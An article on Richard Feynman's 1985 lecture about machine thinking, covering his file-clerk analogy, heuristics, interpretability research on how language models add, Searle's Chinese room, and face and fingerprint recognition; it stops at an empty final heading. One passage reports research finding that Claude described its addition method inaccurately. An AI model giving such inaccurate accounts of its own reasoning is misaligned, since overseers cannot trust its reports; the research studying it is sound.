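# Richard Feynman's 1985 lecture on whether machines can think

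## The talk, its audience and the recordings

On 26 September 1985 the American physicist Richard Feynman (1918–1988), a winner of the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave a lecture on how computers work and then took questions. Someone in the audience asked whether there would ever be a machine that thinks like human beings and is more intelligent than they are. Feynman answered that machines will not think like people, because engineers build them from different materials and aim at efficiency, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He said that whether they will be more intelligent depends on what one means by intelligence. A second questioner asked whether computers can discover new ideas and relationships by themselves. Feynman replied mainly with the story of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won a naval war game with fleets no human player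 had thought of. A recording of the two answers circulates online as "Can Machines Think?".

### Feynman's work on computers

By 1985 Feynman, a physicist, was spending a good deal of his time on computing. In *Richard Feynman and computation*, Hey (1999) traces this interest to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where Feynman took charge of a group that ran bomb calculations on IBM sorting and adding machines. In 1981 Feynman joined the physicist John Hopfield and the chip designer Carver Mead to teach a course on the physics of computation at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). From autumn 1983 he gave his own course there, "Potentialities and Limitations of Computing Machines", which Hey later edited into a book.

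He also had a job in the computer industry, at Thinking Machines Corporation. In the spring of 1983 W. Daniel Hillis, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told him over lunch about a plan for a computer with a million small processors working at once. Hillis recounts in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* that Feynman called it the dopiest idea he had ever heard, but agreed by the end of the meal to spend the summer working on it. Feynman's main task was to analyse the router, the part that carries messages between processors. He calculated that each chip needed five message buffers, while the engineers had calculated seven. When the chips proved too big to manufacture, the company went down to five, and the machine worked.

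Neither of the answers Feynman gave in September 1985 mentions neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. But Mjolsness (2022), in *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates*, recalls from his years as a teaching assistant at Caltech that Feynman had great hopes for them. Feynman imagined bringing up a network like a child, skill by skill, until it could see and use language. Gerald Sussman, a visiting AI researcher from MIT who helped with the course, thought this was naive, while Feynman thought Sussman knew too much about existing AI research to see that progress would come from somewhere else. Mjolsness warns that his memories are decades old, but Hillis independently describes Feynman inviting Hopfield to give the company's first seminar and then working out how to run Hopfield's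 networks on the new machine, with one processor for each artificial neuron.

Seven weeks before that, on 9 August, he had spoken about computers at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. In the printed text, Feynman (2008), *The Computing Machines in the Future*, he begins by listing what he will leave out, which he concedes includes the most important developments to come. First on the list are "smarter machines", by which he meant only machines with a better relationship to their users, so that getting information in and out would take less effort than the complex programming of the day. Such work was often called artificial intelligence, a name he did not like. "Perhaps the unintelligent machines can do even better than the intelligent ones," he said. He then turned to what physics allows in parallel processing, energy use and size.

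The subject came up again in the questions, when a listener asked whether computers had anything in common with the nervous system. Feynman answered with most of the material he would use again in September: the birds and the cheetah, the string of digits that nobody can repeat, the face that anyone can recognise, and the chess program. He had therefore tried out the famous answer on another audience that summer and was not improvising in September. In Tokyo he even added that recognising patterns was perhaps a more important problem for future computers than anything in his prepared talk.

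### Place, date and title

Feynman probably gave the September lecture at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in Big Sur, California, known for meditation and alternative psychology. According to PaperBackSwap's *Idiosyncratic Thinking Workshop*, a listing for a set of audio cassettes, Faustin Bray produced workshops for Feynman at Esalen every year from 1983 to 1986, and those of 1984 and 1985 ran for five days. The listing does not mention a talk on computers. The direct statements that he gave this one at Esalen, to a lay audience, come from viewers' comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, collected in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture*. Feynman assumes no knowledge of computers in the lecture, which fits a lay audience well.

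Technology Networks' *Richard Feynman* and most other pages that carry the talk or a transcript date it to 26 September 1985, but none of them cites a programme, a tape label or any other document from the time. Wailes's viewing notes, *Richard Feynman (Physicist)*, give "1984?" instead. Viewers have also noticed that Feynman is wearing a Thinking Machines T-shirt, which rules out any date before the summer of 1983 but doesn't narrow down the later ones. Since no one firmly states a different date, 26 September 1985 is the one to use.

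The title is less certain. The Estate of Richard Feynman lists a video called "Computers From the Inside Out", without a date or place, separately from the video of the 1985 Esalen workshop. A blog post, *Computers from the Inside Out by Richard Feynman* (2012), gives this lecture that title, but an online library lists it as Feynman (1985), *Hardware, Software and Heuristics*. The blog, the library and the 2012 YouTube upload all print the same description of the lecture, word for word, so they are not independent sources. "Computers from the Inside Out" is the better supported title because the estate uses it. It also fits the talk, which mostly explains what happens inside a computer.

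### The file clerk

Feynman began by objecting to the word "computer". He told the audience that these machines mostly store, find, copy and move information rather than do arithmetic, and he preferred a name he had heard in the business, "data handlers". Singularity Weblog's *Richard Feynman on How Computers Think* highlights his definition: "A glorified, high-class, very fast but stupid filing system."

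To show how a filing system can do anything clever, he put a clerk in front of it and then made the clerk stupider and faster, stage by stage, until an electronic circuit could take over the job. Suppose a company keeps a card for every sale and the manager wants the total for California. A bright clerk needs only the request. A duller one needs a list of steps:

- take the next card from the drawer and look at the line for the state;
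- if it reads "California", add the amount to the running total on a scratch pad;
- put the card back, and stop when there are no cards left.

A clerk who cannot read can still follow the list if he has a slip with "California" written on it and compares it with each card, letter by letter. If the letters are replaced with a code of zeros and ones, he only has to notice whether two marks are the same. Addition can be simplified in the same way. In binary, he needs four rules for adding a pair of digits (0 + 0 is 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are 1, and 1 + 1 is 0 with 1 to carry), and he passes any carry to the next column.

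At this point a machine can replace the clerk. In Tokyo, Feynman had described the kind of part it would use, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and one output. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Four NAND gates can be wired to detect whether two binary digits differ, and enough of them can carry out any computation. Each stage of the argument requires less understanding from the clerk but more steps. The circuit is fast enough to make up for the extra steps, and the manager still gets the same total.

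Teachers still use the file-clerk analogy. A textbook chapter, Safari Books Online's *The File-Clerk Model of Computing*, names it after Feynman and contrasts it with the more common idea of the computer as a calculator. Hauswirth includes it in a catalogue of classroom analogies as *Processor as File Clerk*, where the processor is the clerk and each instruction is one of his actions. He values it for showing how little a single instruction achieves, but adds that it becomes a bit strained if taken too far.

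The clerk follows a procedure, Feynman's word for a complete list of definite steps that a machine can carry out without judgement. Computer scientists would call it an algorithm. The idea is important to his answers because it replaces a vague question about what machines can do with the more precise question of whether anybody knows how to write the list. He also required the procedure to finish in a reasonable time.

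Chess fails the second condition. A perfect procedure for chess is easy to state: try every possible sequence of moves and replies to the end of the game, then pick a move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent. But a typical position offers about thirty legal moves, so looking ahead by ten moves, five for each side, means examining about 30<sup>10</sup>, or 590 trillion, lines of play. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need almost nineteen years, and ten moves is only a small part of a typical game. Chess programs therefore stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, in the simplest case by adding up the pieces each side has left. Feynman described it roughly this way in the lecture, according to one of the viewers in HN Theater's collection. In Tokyo he contrasted the millions of alternatives that a program goes through with the thirty or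 forty positions that a master considers. He said Go was worse because each position offers too many possibilities for the machine to look far ahead.

Instead of trying every possibility, a program can use a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try first. It does not guarantee an answer. Feynman's example for a board game was to start with moves near the centre and leave the corners alone. The program sometimes misses a winning move in the corner, but without the heuristic it would not get an answer at all.

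A program that uses heuristics still follows instructions. It gives up the guarantee of a right answer, but each of its steps is just as definite. The rules of thumb are more cards in the filing cabinet, and the clerk obeys them as blindly as the rest. Feynman stressed this when he introduced Lenat's program as one more filing cabinet.

### Recordings and transcripts

The whole lecture, which runs for more than an hour, was posted on YouTube on 2 June 2012 under yet another title, "Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture". Science and technology sites shared it over the next two years, including insideHPC in *Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture* (2014). It was especially popular with programmers. HN Theater lists a total of 260 upvotes for the video across repeated submissions to Hacker News, with the largest thread in November 2018 and another large one in June 2020. Many commenters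 recommend it as an explanation of computers for beginners, and one who had been programming for some years wrote that it had changed how he thought about computers.

A much larger audience knows only the questions at the end. On 26 November 2019 Lex Clips, the excerpts channel of the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman, posted them as a video of 18 minutes and 26 seconds titled "Richard Feynman: Can Machines Think?". It had 1,991,200 views on 18 November 2025, according to a Japanese blog post, *Richard Feynman : 機械は思考できるか*. Colin Marshall presented the clip to general readers in Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?*, some forty years after the lecture. The clip's title does not come from the lecture. Alan Turing opened his well-known 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?", and neither of Feynman's questioners used that wording. Viewers who start with the clip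 miss the hour on file clerks and procedures, which Feynman's answers depend on throughout. For example, he refers back to it when he says "blind filing clerk" in a remark about fingerprints.

No official transcript seems to exist, and the unofficial ones differ. The fullest, *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers both answers, but an AI program tidied it and some sentences are garbled. In a passage about recognising a friend at a distance, it has "the sky's going" where Veisdal's *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) has "this guy is going". Veisdal's transcript also contains errors (a procedure for recognising Jack becomes one for recognising "a jacket") and stops after the first answer. The versions even differ on the much-quoted closing remark. Machines are showing the necessary weaknesses "of intelligence" in Open Culture's article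 and "of intelligent machines" in the 2025 transcript, while the captions that WordSpike reproduces break off at "of intelligent".

Most of these variants are harmless. The exception is in the story of Lenat's program, where the AI version muddles the wording of a rule the program had generated, and that rule is the point of the anecdote. Anyone quoting Feynman should compare two transcripts for the first answer and use the recording for the second answer.

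## Why a machine would not think the way people do

Feynman's reasons for saying that a machine would never think like a human being can be set out in four steps:

1. Engineers try to make a machine do its job as efficiently as they can with the materials they have.
2. Those materials are not nerves.
3. The most efficient way to do a job depends on the materials.
4. So the machine will do the job differently from a person, and may do it better.

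Feynman stated the first two steps and implied the third through examples. He said that someone who wants to build a machine that moves fast over the ground could watch a cheetah and build legs, but that it is easier to use wheels or to build a vehicle that flies just above the ground. Aeroplanes, he added, fly without flapping their wings, using gasoline to power a propeller or a jet engine.

Feynman's example from mental work was arithmetic. Computers add faster than anybody and by a different method, and he called the two kinds of arithmetic "fundamentally the same" only because they give the same answers. He said nobody would change the computer's method to make it more human. That would be "going backwards", since people do arithmetic slowly and make a lot of mistakes.

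He then tested the audience's memory. He said he would read out a series of digits and ask for every other one in reverse order, but then asked only for the digits in the order he gave them. He read fourteen (1, 7, 3, 9, 2, 6, 5, 8, 3, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3) and assumed that nobody could repeat them. A computer, he said, could take 50,000, return them in any order, add them up and store them for a long time. This is good evidence that machines can do better than people, but not much evidence that they work differently, because a large memory could work the same way as a small one.

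Feynman's argument concerns what engineers will choose to build and leaves open what they could build. Earlier in the lecture he had shown that simple circuits can carry out any procedure, and a description of how nerve cells behave could be one such procedure. Alan Turing had made the same point in a letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951, printed in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024). As long as people can describe a neuron statistically, Turing wrote, a large and fast enough computer can calculate samples of its behaviour. He still did not expect anyone to make a man that way: "It'll just be another species of the thinking genus." Since a machine's materials alone don't prevent it from thinking the way people do, Feynman's argument depends on the claim about efficiency.

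### Birds, aeroplanes and submarines

Early aircraft design borrowed more from birds than Feynman's example suggests. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal studied storks' wings, modelled his gliders' wings on them and believed that flying machines would succeed by beating their wings. In a lecture quoted in *Boltzmann and the art of flying* (2007), the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained that lift comes from the resistance of air on a curved surface, while forward speed can come from either some sort of beating or an airscrew. Aeroplane builders kept the curved surface but did not make the wings beat.

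Birds and aircraft obey the same aerodynamics, so very different parts can do the same job. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares the curved feathers at an eagle's wingtips with the winglets of a commercial jet, both of which save energy. A machine can also copy a bird more closely. *A flapping feathered wing-powered aerial vehicle* (2021) describes one with flapping wings made of real feathers, which took off, stayed up and landed safely. If thinking has its own equivalent of aerodynamics, a silicon machine might have more in common with a brain than comparing a jet with a sparrow suggests. Feynman's examples cannot settle that, because they are all about movement.

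Flight, unlike thinking, also has an agreed test of success, which is whether the aircraft stays up. The definition of flight still needs care, as *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) points out in a reply to people who say that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. A researcher who ignores birds and defines flight loosely may end up building a catapult, which sends things through the air and for some purposes is better than flying. The commentary suggests that the successes of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) may resemble the catapult's. The remedy in both cases is a harder test, which for the catapult could be whether the object it throws can turn round and land.

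Ten months before Feynman's lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used a similar comparison to dismiss the question whether machines can think. In *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address in Austin, Texas, Dijkstra (1984) called it "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers say that an aeroplane flies but not that a submarine swims, although neither copies an animal, so we learn nothing about the machine from the choice of verb. Feynman took the question more seriously and answered that the method would differ. He was also more hopeful about the results, whereas Dijkstra attacked the belief that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper, as a dogma.

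The flight comparison came up again in October 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote that "ghosts:animals :: planes:birds", in a passage quoted in *Speaking with ghosts*. By ghosts he meant language models, which *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* describes as intelligence distilled statistically from human texts. Karpathy does not mention Feynman in the quoted passages. Feynman attributes the difference between machines and people to what they are made of, while Karpathy attributes it to how they came about. In an interview excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy says he hesitates to take inspiration from brains because AI developers are not running the process that produced brains. He allows that further training might bring the ghosts closer to animals or take them further away.

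Feynman's own version of the argument circulates mainly through the video clip and articles about it. Open Culture repeats his arithmetic example and asks why anyone would want a computer that adds as slowly and unreliably as people do. Engineers have since unintentionally built something close to such a computer.

### How a language model adds

Neural networks began as an imitation of nerves. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated his Perceptron, an early network that learned to tell right from left after about fifty attempts. He said it would be the first device to think as the human brain does, according to a news report reprinted in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*. In a Caltech magazine in 1982, John Hopfield compared a processor chip with a stained section of brain. He and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics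 for their work on neural networks, and the award prompted *Moving boundaries* (2024).

Feynman's private hopes for such networks are hard to reconcile with his public view that machines would not think the way people do. As Mjolsness remembers it, the network Feynman wanted to bring up like a child was apparently going to be "person-like". Perhaps Feynman meant only that it would learn things in the order a child does. Mjolsness also thinks Feynman would not have worried that today's successful networks have little connection with neurobiology.

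A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It learns to add without being programmed to, and researchers have begun to find out how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of units that people can label, traced which units influenced which, and suppressed or swapped the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

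Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with units that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a unit for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The model has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have, but the rest of its method is unlike the one taught in schools.

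The unit for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

They also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the school method, but the researchers found that Claude had used the same two paths as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such guidance.

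The researchers acknowledge that their tools gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those capture a small part of what goes on in the model.

Newer work explains some of the mistakes. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small model. A child adds from right to left and knows each carry before it is needed. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to judge the carry from columns it has not yet written out. Wen and colleagues define a quantity for this, the carry potential:

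Φ = r<sub>1</sub>/10 + r<sub>2</sub>/100 + r<sub>3</sub>/1000 + …

Here r<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r<sub>2</sub> the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ with the fraction dropped. In 123 + 392 + 136 the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, the carry is 1, and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The total is 651.

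The model's internal states vary smoothly with Φ, as if they encoded a slightly imprecise estimate of it. A small error in that estimate does no harm when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.98 it can push the estimate past 1, and the model then writes a digit that is one too high. The model's wrong answers do cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues also trained simple programs that could read the right digit from the internal states, even when the model had written the wrong one.

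Models also differ from one another in how they do arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models of different ability on sums such as 143 + 81. In the more capable models, some components pass information along and others combine it, while the less capable ones show no clear division of work.

All this counts against Feynman's reasoning about materials. The chips that run Claude and Qwen can add whole numbers exactly, billions of times a second, while the network running on them estimates. The material is the same, but engineers wrote one method and training on text produced the other, as Karpathy points out. Feynman's conclusion is better supported than his reason for it, since people don't add with a blurred carry either. His remarks about efficiency also still apply. A language model that can use a calculator, or write and run a short program, gets the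 exact answer, and developers now routinely supply such tools.

Researchers still disagree about whether networks and brains come to represent things in the same way, and much of the evidence concerns vision. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that networks trained only to name objects in pictures could predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond, and that networks that were better at naming objects made better predictions. But Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that standard networks relied on texture where people rely on shape, so a network would label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

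Machines and people sometimes use similar strategies with language. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, units for possible rhymes are often active before the second line begins. When they suppressed the unit for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Many people who write verse also choose the rhyme first, but this does not show that their neurons do it in the same way.

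### Chess, masters and lice

Feynman thought people judged machines unfairly. In 1985 chess programs already beat most players, but he said this didn't impress people much because they immediately wanted to see the program play a master. They talked as if every person were that good at everything. By their standard, a machine has to match the best person at each task, which no single person can do.

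Feynman forecast that machines would one day beat every human chess player. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Veisdal notes that Kasparov disputed the result and claimed that the IBM team had intervened. Later programs proved the forecast right, and the best are now far stronger than any human player. Deep Blue won largely by searching through huge numbers of positions, which fits Feynman's view that a machine would not play the way people do. In 2017 the program AlphaZero combined search with a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, and it needed to examine far fewer positions. Feynman would probably have been happy with either approach, since Mjolsness recalls that he regarded the choice between brute-force search and experts' rules of thumb as something to settle by experiment.

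Veisdal connects the remark about the masters with the "AI effect", the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Feynman's complaint was slightly different, that people compare one machine with all the experts at once. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether machines could replace every expert, but it is far too strict as a test of whether something thinks, since almost everybody in the audience would have failed it.

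Feynman told the second questioner that it is very hard to define precisely something that people can do and a computer never will. So people ask about things beyond the result, he said, such as whether the machine will feel good while it works or understand what it is doing. He compared this to asking whether a machine, which has no hair or lice, will be able to scratch the lice out of its hair. He pointed out that machines had long been stronger than people, and that nobody still worried about finding a way to turn the hand that no machine could copy.

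### Searle's room

Many people would say that understanding is an essential part of thinking. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer and a friend of Feynman's, described their view that a computer that seems to think is producing "merely a superficial imitation of human intelligence". The philosopher John Searle had argued for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

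Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer running a program does only what he does in the room.

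The man in Searle's Chinese room resembles Feynman's file clerk, who matches letters he cannot read. Feynman used the clerk to show how much a machine can do without understanding. Searle used the man to argue that the machine still doesn't understand, however much it does, so the two could agree on every fact about its output.

One well-known reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and work outdoors, and would still understand nothing. Another reply is that we can't look inside other people's minds, so we credit them with understanding because of what they say and do, and we should treat a machine the same way. Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions hidden players, relies on the same kind of evidence, though Gonçalves reads it as a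 thought experiment rather than a practical test. Searle responded that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

The lice remark is most convincing if "understanding" means an inner experience that accompanies the work without affecting it. The word often means more than that. A teacher wants to know whether a pupil understands long division because a pupil who does can cope with an unfamiliar problem. Understanding in this sense affects results, so it is fair to test a machine for it. The lice comparison is a poor fit for the question "Will it feel good?", because the answer would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat the machine, even though it may have no bearing on how well the machine plays chess.

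### Understanding the machine

Whether a machine understands its task is a separate question from whether people understand the machine. *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?*, an essay published in Nautilus on 22 January 2026, cites Feynman to argue against mistaking impressive performance for understanding. It imagines him in the back row at a product demonstration, wanting to ask "How do you know?" The essay relies on his 1974 address about "cargo cult science", research that copies the outward forms of science but misses the essential part, and on a line he left on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." It does not mention the 1985 lecture, in which he told people to look at the result and leave out the extras.

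The standard Feynman set for machines in the lecture is compatible with the one he set for himself on the blackboard. The essay touches on whether a system "truly understands anything", but its main concern is people who rely on systems they cannot explain. Searle's argument is irrelevant to that concern, because an engineer could know every rule in the book and still agree with Searle that the room understands nothing.

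Feynman's blackboard line makes being able to create something a condition of understanding it, but does not say that creating it is enough. Language models show that it is not. Anthropic created Claude, but admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do. Working out the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. When Claude added 36 and 59, it gave the right answer but described its method incorrectly, and researchers needed outside measurements to discover the error.

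Hillis remembers that Feynman would start on a new problem at Thinking Machines by asking questions such as "How can you tell if the answer is right?" Judging a machine by its results depends on honest results, and Mjolsness expects that Feynman would have been wary of modern AI research, with its selective reporting and overtraining on benchmarks. Feynman called that sort of thing in science "too much happy talk".

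## Recognising faces, matching fingerprints and forecasting weather

Feynman said that computers were better than people at arithmetic and remembering digits, but that people were better at recognising each other. In his examples, you know that a woman walking down the street is Jane by her wiggle, and that a man too far away to see properly is Jack by the way his hair flips at the back of his head. People do this in a moment, but Feynman said that nobody had turned it into a definite procedure, or at least not one that ran at a reasonable speed.

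Feynman considered the obvious procedure of storing many pictures of Jack and comparing the new view with each of them. Storing them is easy, because a newspaper photograph is only a pattern of black and white dots. The comparison fails because the light, the distance and the tilt of the head have all changed since the pictures were taken. Twenty settings each for light, distance, tilt and turn would require 160,000 pictures, and these would still not account for changes such as a haircut.

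Fingerprints are also hard to match, although they seem easier than faces because they are flat and the pattern lasts for life. Feynman pointed out that the finger may be dirty or turned at an angle, that pressure squashes the ridges out of place, and that the owner may have grown a wart since the last print.

### A row of five dots

Counting mismatched dots can identify the wrong person, even in a picture of only five dots. Suppose the stored picture of Jack is 01100, where 1 is a black dot and 0 a white one. If Jack moves one place to the right, his picture becomes 00110, which differs from the stored one in two positions. A stranger whose picture is 01000 differs in only one, so a clerk who counts mismatches will choose the stranger.

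Now suppose the clerk instead looks for a feature, two black dots side by side. He slides a two-dot window along the row. In 00110 he sees 00, 01, 11 and 10, so he finds the feature at the third position. In 01000 he sees 01, 10, 00 and 00, so he rejects the stranger.

This detector is crude and would also accept 01110. A useful system needs many detectors, and more detectors that respond to arrangements of the first ones. Somebody also has to choose which features to detect, but nobody can list the ones that make the back of a head look like Jack's.

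### How a network learns what to look for

A neural network can find such features from labelled examples. The window has two weights, one for each dot. At every stop, the network adds up the weights of the black dots, and it outputs "Jack" if the highest score along the row is above 1.5. The weights start at arbitrary values, here 1.2 and 0.1. After a miss, the network adds 0.4 to the weight of each black dot in the highest-scoring window, and after a false alarm it subtracts 0.4.

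| Picture | Weights | Highest score | Answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00110 (Jack) | 1.2 and 0.1 | 1.3 | wrong | add 0.4 to both |
| 01000 (stranger) | 1.6 and 0.5 | 1.6 | wrong | subtract 0.4 from the first |
| 00110 (Jack) | 1.2 and 0.5 | 1.7 | right | none |
| 01000 (stranger) | 1.2 and 0.5 | 1.2 | right | none |

After only two corrections, the program detects neighbouring black dots, although nobody told it to. It also recognises Jack at 01100, a position that was not among its examples.

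Real networks have millions of weights in many layers, so the training program must work out how much each weight contributed to a mistake. The usual method, backpropagation, sends the error at the output backwards through the layers along the same connections, as Mjolsness explains. The sliding window, which uses one set of weights at every position, is an example of weight sharing. Mjolsness adds that a network's design takes very little information to write down. Almost everything else in a trained network comes from the data.

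Developers cannot train a face recognition network on everyone it will ever have to recognise, so they train it on photographs of other people until it turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for two photographs of the same person. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the remaining steps. The program calculates a similarity score for two lists, and the system's owner sets the threshold above which two faces count as the same person. A single stored photograph of Jack can then be enough to recognise him, but the network still needs the big collection of pictures, mostly of other people, to learn which differences to ignore.

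A trained network is still a procedure in Feynman's sense, because his file clerk could carry it out by multiplying and adding, given enough time. People wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, and training then produced the rule for recognising Jack.

### What police computers could do in 1985

Police forces were already matching fingerprints by computer when Feynman called it "almost possible" and admitted that he didn't know where the work stood.

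Work on automated fingerprint matching had begun in 1963, when the FBI asked two engineers at what is now NIST for help because its clerks could no longer keep up with a criminal file of about 15 million people, according to *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)* by Moses, Higgins and colleagues. The engineers studied how human examiners compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. They then planned a machine that would list the position and direction of each point and compare the lists. One of the engineers, Joe Wegstein, spent about fifteen years making the matching program cope with distortion and stretched skin, the sort of complications that Feynman described. The FBI received its first five production readers in 1975 and 1976.

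San Francisco voters approved the purchase of a fingerprint-matching system in 1982, and the Japanese company NEC won the contract after a test on fifty prints from real cases. The system went online in February 1984, according to Government Technology's *The Latent Potential of Latent Prints*, and about one in five of the crime-scene prints that the police entered matched somebody on file. Kenneth Moses and colleagues report ten times as many identifications from such prints in 1984 as before. Moses led the campaign for the system, so he is not neutral, but the district attorney did need five more prosecutors to handle the cases.

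The best-known success came less than four weeks before Feynman's lecture. In August 1985 police were looking for the Night Stalker, a serial killer who had terrorised Los Angeles for months. Time reported that California's new system, Cal-ID, matched a smudged print from an orange Toyota to Richard Ramirez, a 25-year-old drifter, three minutes after it received its first assignment. That October, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Crime and Fingerprints* noted that Cal-ID was still not fully operational.

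The search may have been easier than it sounds. *This Day In History* says that investigators had apparently already heard the name Ramirez and checked the print only against men with that name. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 56* says that Cal-ID scored each stored print by the relative positions of its ridge points, and a human examiner then confirmed the match.

Feynman was therefore slightly out of date. The technology was still new. In May 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Fingerprint Project Touches Off Controversy* reported that one bidder for California's contract had protested that no company could show six months of operation with the required equipment. Feynman's choice of example was a bigger mistake than his timing. He used fingerprints to illustrate a skill that people could not write down, but the engineers had asked examiners what they did and written it down, which nobody managed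 to do for recognising Jack by his hair.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

NIST now runs regular tests of both technologies. In its fingerprint tests, a program from the company Tech5 searched 1.6 million images of index fingers. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, from September 2025, gives the program's miss rate as 0.1%, at a setting where at most one in a thousand searches for people not on file produced a false match. Crime-scene prints are much harder to match because they are often smudged fragments. Moses and colleagues put the chance of finding the right person from such prints at 70 to 80%, based on older contract requirements.

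Face recognition improved later and faster. NIST reported that at least 28 developers had programs in 2018 that beat the best one from late 2013, after the field had turned to deep neural networks. According to NIST, by 2019 the best programs missed close to 0.1% of people in a gallery of 12 million if the portraits were good. In August 2025 the American company ROC did about as well with photographs from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks, searched against 1.6 million faces. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gives ROC's miss rate as just below "0.001 percent", but NIST reports these rates as proportions, so the rate was probably just below 0.1%. A year later IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but did not give the error rate.

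Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and had the programs search for it using photographs of him from other years. Programs ranked him first even from a full side view and from a picture with his face in shadow. Feynman had described changes of this kind as preventing a computer from matching a face to stored pictures. For one of the hardest photographs, Grother was not among the first fifty candidates.

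According to Grother, the remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, injuries, long gaps between photographs and faces that were still growing. A 2024 program missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men it searched for when their stored photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The programs also confuse identical twins. False matches are more common in some populations than in others. One program matched two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, but about once in 1,600 if both were born in Vietnam.

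A search can also do harm when the right person isn't in the gallery. Police often set the program to return a fixed number of candidates, so it returns the nearest faces even when none is the right person. Grother discusses Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested by mistake after such searches.

Grother considers face recognition programs far superior to people at recognising strangers, but he thinks people may still be better with images and videos of somebody they know well. Feynman's examples were about people you know, so Open Culture's comment that "the tables have turned" is true of strangers but may not be true of his examples.

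Programs are less reliable at recognising Jane by her walk. Most of them work from silhouettes in video, and researchers score them by how often the first guess is right. *Watch Where You Move* (2025) reports 95.5% on CASIA-B, a set of 124 people filmed under controlled conditions, sometimes carrying bags or wearing different clothes. Recognition is harder in ordinary surroundings, where *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW. Gait3D's footage comes from a supermarket and its test covers 1,000 people, while GREW's comes from 882 cameras (Huang, Hou and colleagues, *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition*, 2026).

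Feynman may have overestimated how well people recognise a friend by their walk. In 1977 the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski showed viewers their friends walking, with only points of light on the joints visible. The viewers named the right friend 38% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among the six walkers. In the street, Jane's friends can also use her coat, her height and the time of day to recognise her.

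### Weather and the procedure

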